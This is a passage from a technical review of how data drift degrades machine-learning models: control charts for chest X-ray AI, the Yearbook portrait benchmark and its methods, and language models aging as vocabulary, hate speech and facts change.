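The ranking of the methods changed when the researchers tried to predict which alterations would lower the AUC. Using the change in average probabilities then gave an error 63% larger than always guessing the average loss, while using MMD on the features gave an error 43% smaller. One measure cannot predict both kinds of harm, because a uniform rise in scores, as in the mammography example, makes them wrong as probabilities without changing the AUC. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind it wants to predict before it chooses a monitor.

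The exact percentages would probably differ in a hospital, because the alterations were artificial and even the weakest applied to every image. Both original networks also had AUCs (0.73 and 0.71) below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The two newer networks reached about 0.77 and gave the same result for changes that cannot affect the scores.

Badea and colleagues recommend different responses to different alarms. If only the features have changed, staff should check the scanner settings, the image processing and where the images come from. They should replace the network or return to an older version only if there is further evidence, such as labels that show more errors or a change in the network's outputs. The hospital still needs labels, but it can use the alarms to decide when to collect them.

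### Control charts at two British hospital trusts

Instead of testing separate windows, a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart updates a running total after every X-ray. Small deviations in the same direction add up, so the chart can reveal a lasting change that would be too small to see in a single window. In its standard form, a chart for an increase in positive results starts at S = 0 and follows

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t)

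The weight w_t compares two explanations for the latest result. If p is the expected probability of a positive result, and the chart looks for a doubling of the odds, then

w_t = ln(2 / (1 + p)) for a positive result

w_t = −ln(1 + p) for a negative result

Suppose the network usually marks 10% of similar patients as positive. A positive result adds 0.60 to a running total, and a negative one subtracts 0.095. While the rate stays at 10%, the total falls on average and keeps returning to zero. If the odds of a positive result double, the rate becomes 18% and the total rises by about 0.03 per X-ray on average, so it reaches an alarm limit of 4 after roughly 130 X-rays. The amounts depend on each patient's expected probability of a positive result, which is called risk adjustment. For an older patient with an expected probability of 30%, a positive result adds only 0.43 because it is less surprising.

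Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried such charts at two British National Health Service trusts. They ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images, 898 at one site and 564 at the other. The system is "federated", meaning the X-rays stay in each hospital and only summary results leave. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

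They charted each product's results for each finding, adjusted for age and sex, using one chart to detect a doubling of the odds and another to detect a halving. They ran 5,000 simulations to choose alarm limits that gave each chart about a 5% chance of a false alarm. At the first site, one product triggered three alarms, two of them for fewer positive results than expected. The other product triggered one, for a possible mass in the middle of the chest.

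Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some of the alarms may be due to chance. If each product had 20 findings (an assumed number), the 80 charts would produce an average of four false alarms, as many as the study found, so all of the alarms could be due to chance.

The system also flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays (8.7%) at the first site as unusual, and Luis and colleagues report that 90% of those had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. This may help staff to correct bad images, but the number flagged is not evidence of drift. The method sets its limit slightly above the value that 90% of the hospital's own images fall below, so it will flag a little under 10% of them however good they are.

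There are no results of either kind for the second site because the platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days and the researchers extracted it too late. A hospital that wants to investigate an alarm, or compare this winter with the last one, needs to keep this data much longer.

The third part of the system tracked how often human readers accepted the software's findings. Four readers at each site reviewed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions. At the first site, agreement started at about 72% and did not rise. At the second, it rose from about 70% to about 83%, according to the fitted model. The readers may have learned when the software was reliable or begun to accept its answers too readily. Distinguishing between these explanations would require correct diagnoses, which the study did not have. No individual reader's chart crossed its limits.

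Such a change would matter for comparisons with human readers, like the one that exposed the mammography update in Scotland. That comparison worked because the readers had not seen the software's results. If readers follow the software, both rates can rise together, and comparing them then won't show that the software has changed.

### Alarms that return every winter

Chest infections are more common in winter, so a drift detector with a reference set from summer can raise an alarm every winter. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) gives seasonal disease as an example of label shift. The network may still recognise pneumonia as well as before, and staff who investigate the same harmless alarm each December may eventually ignore a real one.

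Seasonal change can also affect comparisons between short moving windows. In the study at Trillium, the two 30-day windows were separated by a 30-day gap, so a window from March was compared with one from January. The end of winter could therefore have added to the difference caused by the pandemic. Kore and colleagues list seasonal effects among the factors to consider when choosing how many images to compare and how often.

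A season-matched reference set compares this January with earlier Januaries. The same method almost removed Christmas as an anomaly in the Czech traffic records. A season-matched set requires at least one full year of data, and one year may not be typical. If the only earlier January fell in a mild flu season, an ordinary January will look like drift. A year-old reference set is also more likely to predate a change of scanner, which would trigger an alarm unrelated to the season. The hospital would need records of equipment changes to identify the cause.

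Control charts can also account for seasons if the expected probability p depends on the month as well as on age and sex, so that a normal winter increase in positive results does not raise the total. Luis and colleagues made sure that their sample covered different seasons, but their charts adjusted only for age and sex. A winter rise in infections could therefore look as if the software had begun to report too many positive results.

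Season matching removes alarms about recurring drift, whether or not the drift is harmful. If a network does badly every winter, this winter's images look like last winter's, so the monitor raises no alarm. Hospitals can find out whether the drift is harmful by labelling some images from each season, ideally before they rely on the monitor.

*Dashi*, a free software library, helps analysts identify the kind of drift in their data. It calculates the distance between the data distributions for each pair of months, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. It then plots each month as a point, with similar months close together. Seasonal data form a loop that returns to the same region each year, while a new scanner would move the points to another region, where they would stay. The library works with tables, so users must first convert X-rays into features.

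### What the US regulator has asked

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has been collecting advice on monitoring since 2025. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. Its questions cover much of what these studies leave open:

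- Which measures do hospitals and manufacturers use to judge safety and effectiveness in practice, and over what period?
- How do they divide the work between human experts and automated monitoring?
- What triggers a closer evaluation?
- How do they define a loss of performance, and how do they respond to it?
- How does the way clinicians use a device affect its performance over time?

The FDA issued the request on 30 September 2025 and accepted comments until 1 December, according to *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington. The agency asked especially for methods that clinics already use on a large scale. The request is not guidance and sets no rules.

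In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, in which it again asked about monitoring after release. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA had also published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their use. That guidance is still not final, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that completing it is one of the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

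The FDA has also begun to pay for monitoring. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. ECRI was already looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate these devices, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI advises hospitals that buy such a device to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to switch it off.

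## School portraits across a century

American high schools have photographed their final-year students in much the same pose for over a hundred years, so their yearbooks show how people's appearance has changed. For *A Century of Portraits* (2015), Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues downloaded 949 scanned yearbooks from libraries and online archives. They cropped and aligned the faces and kept 37,921 front-facing portraits from 1905 to 2013. The dataset is known as Yearbook, and in its standard task a network classifies the student in each portrait as male or female.

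A classifier labelled the portraits by appearance, not from school records, and crowd workers settled the difficult cases. About 53% of the portraits are labelled "female". Yao and colleagues, who included Yearbook in their Wild-Time benchmark, warn that such labels exclude non-binary people and may misgender transgender people.

### Hair, smiles and scanners

Ginosar and colleagues used an algorithm to find the women's styles that best distinguish each decade. It picked out finger waves in the 1930s, pin curls in the 1940s and 1950s, bobs and flips in the 1960s, long hair and Afros in the 1970s, perms in the 1980s and 1990s, and long straight hair in the 2000s. Most men wore suits throughout. The researchers also measured smiles by lip curvature. Smiles grew from the 1900s to the 1950s, shrank in the 1960s and then grew again, and women smiled more than men in every period.

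The students changed too. In the early 1900s fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school, and by the end of the 1960s almost 50% did. Until the middle of the century, high schools left out most African Americans, especially in the South.

These changes partly reveal when a portrait was taken. Ginosar and colleagues trained a network to date portraits of female students. It predicted the exact year, out of 83 possible years, in 11.3% of cases, compared with 1.2% for guessing, and its median error was four years. The researchers kept training and test portraits from the same school at least ten years apart, because the network might otherwise have relied on how a particular yearbook was photographed or scanned.

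### Covariate shift or concept drift?

If the whole portrait is enough to tell whether a student is a boy or a girl, the correct label for a given portrait is the same in any year, and new hairstyles and better cameras cause only covariate shift. But if a network relies mainly on hair, the link between that clue and the correct label can also change. As an invented example, suppose that half the students are girls and that in 1960 hair covers the ears of 60% of girls and 1% of boys. A student with covered ears then has a 98% chance (0.60/0.61) of being a girl. If the share among boys rises to 40% by 1975 while the share among girls stays the same, that chance falls to 60%.

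Wild-Time worsens this problem by shrinking the portraits from 96 by 96 pixels to 32 by 32, which removes eight ninths of the pixels. In some of these pictures, hair may be the best remaining clue. The most probable label for the same blurred picture can then differ between 1960 and 1975, which is concept drift in the narrow sense.

Nobody has measured how much of the drift belongs to each kind. Yao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their benchmark. Holzinger and Colletti consider their results consistent with both.

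### Training before 1970, testing afterwards

The best-known result on Yearbook dates from 2022. Yao and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on portraits from 1930 to about 1970 and tested it on later ones. They compared ordinary training, which simply minimises the average error on all the training portraits, with 12 alternatives. These are the results for ordinary training and four of the others:

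| Training method | Held-out portraits up to 1970 | Later portraits | Worst later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.0% | 79.5% | 63.1% |
| Averaging the weights from several points in training (SWA) | 98.5% | 84.3% | 67.9% |
| Blending portraits that have the same label (LISA) | 96.6% | 83.7% | 68.5% |
| Fine-tuning on each year in order | 95.4% | 82.0% | 69.6% |
| Matching features across periods (CORAL) | 98.2% | 77.5% | 59.3% |

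SWA did best on the later portraits, but its lead over ordinary training could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues trained each network three times, and the three scores for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 6.2 points. No method, including SWA, was consistently better than ordinary training across the benchmark's six tasks, which also cover satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and scientific papers.

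The drop of 18.5 points on Yearbook is larger than a typical choice of dates would give, because Yao and colleagues tried several dates for dividing each dataset and kept the one with the largest drop. They also report an average drop of 20% across the tasks, but their table for ordinary training shows an average drop of 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores.

A comparison network trained on portraits from all years scored 94.6% on the later portraits, so most of the drop in accuracy came from a lack of recent training data. Accuracy on the worst year was only 78.6%, which suggests that some years are harder than others even for a network that has seen them. The description of this test does not rule out overlap between the training and test portraits, which would make both figures too high.

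### An invariant feature can stop being invariant

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, belongs to a family called invariant learning. These methods look for features that behave the same way in every part of the training data, in the hope that they will keep doing so. Yao and colleagues divided the training years into overlapping five-year windows and added a penalty to the usual loss. In simplified form:

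loss = classification loss + λ · average of (‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖²)

The average is over pairs of windows a and b. Here μ_a is the mean of the network's features in window a, C_a is their covariance (how much they vary, separately and together), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature whose mean changes between windows raises the loss, so training discourages the network from using it.

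The CORAL penalty can only respond to changes within the training years. If few boys had hair over their ears at any time between 1930 and 1965, covered ears would look like a stable sign of a girl, and CORAL would not discourage the network from using them. The sign would stop working once boys' hair grew longer. Women smiled more than men throughout the training years, but the average size of smiles changed, so CORAL could discourage the network from using them.

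CORAL can also penalise a perfect feature when the share of girls changes. A feature that is 1 for every girl and 0 for every boy has a mean of 0.5 in a window with 50% girls and 0.6 in a window with 60%, and CORAL penalises that difference. Yao and colleagues found that the class shares in all their datasets changed over time. They conclude that an invariant feature may be valid only for a limited period, and that a useful method would have to detect when to replace it.

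### Predicting the next set of weights

If features do not stay the same, a network might instead learn how they change. The simplest version takes the latest weights θ_t and continues in the direction in which they last moved:

θ_future = θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_{t−1})

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested extrapolating the trend in a network's weights on Yearbook and several other datasets, along with averaging past weights and some of the methods from Wild-Time. None consistently did better than using the latest network. On a news task, they even used future data to choose how far to move the weights, and moving them backwards sometimes worked better than continuing the trend. They argue that no method can be reliable without an assumption about how the data will change.

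Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, make such an assumption and get much better results. Their method, LoTiC, builds on LoRA, with which the camera-trap researchers fine-tuned BioCLIP 2. Between LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A, it inserts a small square matrix that depends on the date t:

W_t = W + B F_t A, with F_t = e^{tK}

B, A and K stay the same for all dates, so the network only has to learn one smooth path. If F_t were a single number and K were −0.035 per year, the correction would halve about every 20 years, and the formula would give its value for 1990 as easily as for 1960.

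Cai and colleagues trained on portraits from 1930 to 1969 and tested on those from 1970 to 2013. They started from two sizes of DINOv2, a model pretrained on a large collection of images:

| Training method | DINOv2, 86 million weights | DINOv2, 300 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA | 86.2% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning in order of date | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| LoTiC | 90.7% | 93.9% |

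Even ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 scored well above the 79.5% reported in 2022. Part of the reason may be that DINOv2 was pretrained on modern photographs, which gave it some information about the later decades before it was fine-tuned on the portraits. Nobody in 1970 could have pretrained a model on photographs from those decades, just as nobody today can pretrain one on photographs from the 2040s.

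All three methods had that advantage equally, so it does not explain LoTiC's lead over the other two. But the lead does depend on the assumed path. When Cai and colleagues replaced the exponential formula for F_t with a recurrent network, the smaller model scored 87.1%, lower than it did with simple fine-tuning in date order.

### Twenty-one networks, one year at a time

All these tests on Yearbook except those of Madaan and colleagues split the data at about 1970. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti trained a separate network on the data up to each of 104 years and tested each network on every year, which fills a complete drift matrix. They repeated this for 21 kinds of network, with five training runs each.

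Twelve of the 21 networks were trained only on the portraits. These were small, medium and large versions of four designs: plain networks that treat the pixels as an unordered list, convolutional networks, residual networks (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) and vision transformers. The other nine were pretrained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, which the researchers froze, training only a final layer on the portraits.

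Here are six of the 21. The last column shows how much of its lead over guessing, which scores 50%, each network lost:

| Network | Same year as the end of training | Later years | Points lost | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large residual | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| Smallest plain | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
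| ViT-S16, frozen | 72.2% | 61.8% | 10.4 | 47% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

(The paper's text gives the smallest plain network's starting accuracy as 69.3% in one place and 62.3% in another. Its table shows that 62.3% is the score on later years.)

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks with the highest initial accuracy are the least robust, which is true if losses are measured in percentage points. The convolutional networks lost up to 13.9 points, the frozen encoders between 7.9 and 10.4, and the smallest plain network only 7.1. But a network that starts at 69.4% can lose only 19.4 points before it is no better than guessing. As a share of the initial lead over guessing, the smallest plain network lost slightly more than the large convolutional one, and most of the frozen encoders lost even more.

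Accuracy on later years matters more than either measure of loss when choosing a network. The large convolutional network had the highest accuracy on those years of all 21 networks, at 79.0%, which was nearly ten points above the smallest plain network's score before any drift.

### How the averages exaggerate the loss

The way the study averages its scores also makes accurate networks appear to lose accuracy faster. Only about 730 of the portraits date from before 1930. Networks trained on these alone account for 20 of the 104 in-distribution scores (19%), but about 35% of the scores on later years, because earlier networks can be tested on more later years. The average for later years therefore gives more weight to networks that had very little training data.

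A hypothetical network scores 50% on every test year if its training ends before 1930, and 95% if it ends later. Its accuracy doesn't fall over time, but its in-distribution average is 86.3% and its average for later years is 79.3%, an apparent loss of seven points. A weaker network that reaches 70% instead of 95% appears to lose only three points. The real effect is probably smaller, since 700 portraits are enough for a network to learn something, but it still favours weak networks.

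The results for individual training dates avoid this problem:

| Network | Trained through 1944: tested on 1944 | Later years | Trained through 1978: tested on 1978 | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional | 97.1% | 80.2% | 85.9% | 91.4% |
| Smallest plain | 65.8% | 57.9% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| CLIP, frozen | 94.3% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 74.8% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 82.7% | 62.4% | 60.3% | 59.9% |

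When trained on data through 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 16.7, although the encoders lost less overall. The encoders are therefore not steadier for every training date. Their low accuracy probably comes from freezing them rather than from pretraining, because Cai and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning larger versions of DINOv2.

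Accuracy on Yearbook sometimes rises as the training data get older. When trained on portraits through 1978, 18 of the 21 networks did better on later years than on 1978 itself. The portraits of the late 1970s must have been unusually hard to classify, and those that followed easier. Yao and colleagues also found higher accuracy on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s.

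### Where the networks look

To find out what the networks had learned, Holzinger and Colletti made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. When the large convolutional network was trained on portraits up to 1950, its map highlighted scattered areas of the cheeks and mouth. When the training portraits extended to 1970, the map narrowed to two spots at the eyes. The plain network's map covered the whole picture, including the background, in both cases.

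Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the precise details the convolutional network uses are tied to their period and lose their meaning first. The maps are weak evidence for this because they show where a network is sensitive, but not whether it responds to make-up, glasses, lighting or the shape of the eyes, some of which change much faster than others. The plain network on the map was also the largest of its kind, which lost 12.2 points, not the one that lost 7.1. Covering the eyes in portraits from different decades would be a more direct test.

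The study also cannot fully separate the effect of a network's design from the effect of its size. The smallest plain, convolutional and residual networks all lost fewer points of accuracy than larger networks of the same type.

### Reviews and scientific papers

The same comparison on text is further evidence that the steadiest model is not always the most accurate. On Amazon reviews, where the networks predict the star rating, DeBERTa-v3 was the steadiest but had a higher error on later reviews (0.849) than the recurrent network that aged fastest (0.824). A small transformer had the lowest error, at 0.776.

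Models that stayed accurate on one task did not necessarily stay accurate on another. In classifying scientific papers into seven subjects, the networks that Holzinger and Colletti trained themselves started with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 and lost about 0.03, whatever their design. DeBERTa-v3 lost 0.065, the second-largest loss of any model. The trained networks all received their text through RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that had already learned much of the later vocabulary, so these tests probably understate how fast a network would lose accuracy without it.

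### Failure to adapt or harder portraits?

As in the last column of a drift matrix, comparing an old network with an up-to-date one helps to show whether the new portraits are simply harder. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn this comparison into a score. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy of a network trained in year t and tested in year τ, their basic measure is

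g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

with a maximum of 1. If an old network scores 72% where a new one scores 80%, g is 0.9. The Temporal Adaptation Score applies the same idea to several years at once, dividing the old network's average accuracy over the following years by the average of networks trained in each of those years.

For most starting years, accuracy fell little. Ordinary training averaged 94.7% on the year of training and 91.8% on the years that followed, with a low of 70.3%. Around 1970, however, one method's accuracy fell from about 99% to 77%, while its adaptation score, which compares its accuracy with that of networks trained on the later years, stayed near 90%. Those networks would therefore have averaged about 86% (77/0.9). By this calculation, roughly 13 of the 22 points lost came from harder portraits and 9 from a failure to adapt.

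That division depends on how good the newer networks are. A single year contains only a few hundred portraits, so a network trained on one year may do badly for lack of data. The network that Yao and colleagues trained on all years reached 94.6% on portraits from after 1970, which suggests that these portraits are easier to classify than the 86% implies. The division also doesn't account for guessing, which would score 50%. The old network beat guessing by 27 points and the newer networks beat it by 36, so the old network kept 75% of their advantage over guessing, not 90%.

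Iovine and colleagues propose two further measures, which they calculated for the satellite images of FMoW-Time but not for Yearbook. The Stability Horizon is the longest time after training at which g is still at or above a chosen limit δ. The Drift Horizon is the first year h in which a running total exceeds a limit λ:

S_h = max(0, S_{h−1} + |A(t, t+h) − A(t, t)| − ε)

The constant ε keeps small fluctuations from adding up, much as in the control charts for chest X-rays. The formula uses the size of the change, not its direction, so a network that improves can also trigger it. This might happen on Yearbook with a network trained through 1978.

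On the satellite images, a network fine-tuned year by year had an average Stability Horizon of 5.1 years, but δ was set at 0.6, so a network counted as stable even after losing 40% of the achievable accuracy. Its average Drift Horizon was 6.4 years. Most of the other methods also averaged about six years, which Iovine and colleagues interpret as a common limit to how long adaptation lasts. However, the test lasted only six years for each network, and any network whose total had not exceeded the limit by then was given a 7. Eight of the ten values behind the 6.4 were sevens, so the average reflects the length of the test more than when these networks fail.

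## Language models as words, topics and facts change

Hairstyles in the yearbook portraits took years to change, but a news event can put a new name into millions of sentences within a day. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers also adapt such models to classify text or answer questions. Three kinds of change can make them outdated:

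- **New words and topics appear.** Hardly anyone wrote "COVID-19" before 2020. This is mainly covariate shift if the rules for labelling a text stay the same.
- **Words change their meaning or tone.** "Gammon" used to mean ham and became a political insult as well. For a classifier that sees the word with little context, this is concept drift.
- **Facts become false.** Anne Hidalgo was mayor of Paris until 28 March 2026. The question "Who is the mayor of Paris?" now has a different right answer, which is also concept drift.

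### Perplexity on later text

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) · Σ ln p_i)

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Suppose it gives the four words of a headline probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/10 and 1/10. The perplexity is the fourth root of 2 · 4 · 10 · 10, or 5.3. If the last word is instead the name of a new minister, with a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity rises to 16.8.

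Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained one network on text up to September 2017 and a control network on an equal amount of text that included 2018 and 2019. They tested both on articles from those two years:

| Test text | Control | Trained to September 2017 | Increase | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
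| News (larger collection) | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The older network fell further behind as the test articles became more recent. The control network for the larger news collection had by far the largest share of recent text in its training data, so the 16% figure does not show that this collection's language changed fastest.

The older network's predictions worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 words that had become much more common since the training period, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The network's perplexity on these words was 110 overall. It was 695 at a word's first appearance in an article, but only 76 at the second if the first was still in the text available to the network, because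 the network could then copy the word. Web search relies on the same ability, since it adds new text to a model's input without changing the model's weights.

A network with 60% more weights had a 5.5% lower perplexity, but its performance declined just as fast. By late 2019 the smaller control network did better than the larger outdated one. Even the larger network had only 448 million weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

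Whether an outdated model gives wrong answers depends on the task. Accuracy on questions about who held government posts in 2019 dropped substantially as the training data got older. When the model could read an article containing the answer, ending its training a year earlier did not change its accuracy.

### Why some tasks age faster

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One!*, compared eight tasks by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on labelled text from different periods. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

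F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

They calculated it for each class, averaged the results and scaled them to 100. To estimate the yearly loss, they compared networks trained in different periods on the same test set, as in one column of a drift matrix:

| Task | Points lost per year of distance |
|---|---|
| Party of the US politician who wrote a tweet | 7.72 |
| Newspaper that published an article | 5.46 |
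| Whether a name in a tweet is a person, organisation or place | 0.96 |
| Type of a scientific term | 0.67 |
| Star rating of a Yelp review | 0.26 |

On tweets, models that predict the author's political party lost accuracy eight times as fast as models that classify names, so how fast the language changes cannot be the whole explanation. A person's name still refers to a person five years later, but a tweet attacking the president probably came from a Republican in 2015, under Barack Obama, and from a Democrat in 2020, under Donald Trump. Models that predict Yelp ratings lost accuracy slowly because the vocabulary of the reviews hardly changed and "amazing food" still went with many stars.

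A network fine-tuned on political tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on tweets from that year and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. A network fine-tuned on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on tweets from the same year, so about 13 of the 43 points lost came from harder tweets and 30 from outdated training data. Some of the 30 may be due to label shift, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

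Pretraining on new unlabelled text did little to help. When Luu and colleagues continued pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020 before fine-tuning on the 2015 labels, the score on 2020 rose only from 48.4 to 50.8. For scientific terms, extra pretraining on scientific writing helped more, but the date of that writing hardly mattered. The score on recent papers rose from 57.2 to 66.8 after pretraining on recent papers, and to 66.4 after pretraining on papers from before 2000.

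A yearly average can also hide sudden drift. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of German comment moderation, cites earlier work in which outdated classifiers of opinions about vaccines lost about 20% of their performance in the first months of 2020. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained separate classifiers on successive periods of Yelp reviews and of Reddit posts labelled for misinformation. An algorithm then used only the classifiers' weights to group neighbouring periods into phases. Classifiers did better on other periods in their own phase than on periods in other phases, even after Guan accounted for the distance in time. The phases largely followed changes in class frequencies, and the effect was weaker on Yelp, where those frequencies were steadier.

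### Hate speech on Reddit, 2017 to 2022

Abuse changes with politics and events. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the COVID-19 pandemic, and groups sometimes reclaim slurs that others used against them. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, tested 20 models on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best overall:

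| GPT-4o's F1 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Other posts | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older associations, such as "gammon" with ham, and miss newer ones. They did not try to separate changes in meaning from changes in topic or in what people find offensive. The collection dates from 2023, so its annotators presumably judged all the posts within a few years of each other. If so, the labelling standard did not change along with the posts.

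Most of the decline probably has a simpler cause, a fall in the share of hateful posts in the sample. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never identified a hateful post correctly and seems to have labelled everything harmless. Such a model has perfect recall on harmless posts, and its precision equals their share h, so its F1 on them is 2h/(1 + h). Its scores of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022 imply that harmless posts rose from about 50% to 71% of the sample, and hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%.

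Given these shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years, while its specificity, the share of other posts it correctly left unflagged, fell from about 70% to 64%. If neither rate had changed, the smaller share of hateful posts alone would have lowered its F1 on them from 0.76 to 0.63, close to the 0.60 it actually scored. Its F1 on other posts would have risen to 0.79, but it held steady (second row of the table) because false alarms became more common. These estimates are rough because the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts, so each percentage could be off by several points.

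In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word with the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". Six of the 20 models then classified more than 10% of the sentences differently, and GPT-4o did so for 9.4%. Some of these changes may be due to rewording in general rather than to the new words.

Classifiers can also fail on older text. According to *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian hate-speech model trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023 scored an average F1 above 88 (out of 100) on posts from 2020 to 2022, but only in the mid-50s to mid-60s on posts from 2013 to 2015. Training on all the years gave steadier results, while training on each year separately did worse overall, probably because a single year had too few examples.

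### When the labels change and the text does not

The measured share of hate speech can depend on the annotators as well as the comments. For *Digital Guardians* (2025), researchers used GPT-4o to find possibly wrong labels in a test set of comments from German newspaper sites. Three people then judged those comments again without seeing the old labels, and agreed with GPT-4o in about 64% of cases. The share of comments labelled as hate speech rose from 20.7% to 25.2%. A monitor that compared the two label sets would have reported an increase in hate speech, although the comments were the same.

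That revision corrected suspected mistakes, so it does not measure a change in social norms. To measure one, comparable groups of people would have to label the same comments years apart. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) compares labels from 2017, 2022 and 2023, but different kinds of annotators supplied them, so a difference could come from the date or the people.

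A word that is a slur today may have been neutral when a historical text was written. *HALTT* (2026) describes a hate lexicon that records the separate senses of words over more than a century. With this record, annotators could label an old text by what its words meant at the time. But a website that moderates comments today has to apply its current standard, and needs new labels whenever that standard changes.

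### Why a model's knowledge can end before its stated cutoff

Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. Its knowledge of a particular subject may be older. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated this "effective cutoff" without access to the training data:

1. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023.
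2. They measured a model's perplexity on every version.
3. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The method gave a date of March 2020 for three models trained on a collection that included a Wikipedia copy from that month. But the RedPajama model best matched Wikipedia as it was in 2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023.

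Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and found two causes. Web crawls contain many old pages, so a crawl from 2023 includes copies of Wikipedia articles from earlier years. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software often misses copies that differ by a few words. If a training set contains one copy of the 2023 version of an article and eight slightly different copies from 2019, the model trains mostly on the older facts.

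Developers also define their stated cutoffs differently, which makes the dates hard to compare. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. To estimate a model's cutoff, they test it on consecutive months and look for the month in which its accuracy settles at a lower level. This is meant to help people who test trading strategies on past data, because a model trained on data about later events can seem better at prediction than it is. Both the estimated cutoff and its precision vary between models.

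### Five years of daily news questions

Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, used language models to write more than 31,000 questions from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. Each question asks about an event as if it had not yet happened, for example who will be injured before a baseball game. Average accuracy over the period fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on questions with four options. These are the scores of three models on the four-option questions:

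| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |

A drop in accuracy is expected at a model's training cutoff, because the outcomes of earlier events may have been in its training data, while later ones have to be predicted. But the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 began to decline well before their cutoffs, probably because their training data contained too little recent news, as Dai and colleagues suggest. Part of the average decline came from refusals, which counted as errors. Mixtral 8x7B's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell to 36.0% in 2024, below chance, because it often declined to answer.

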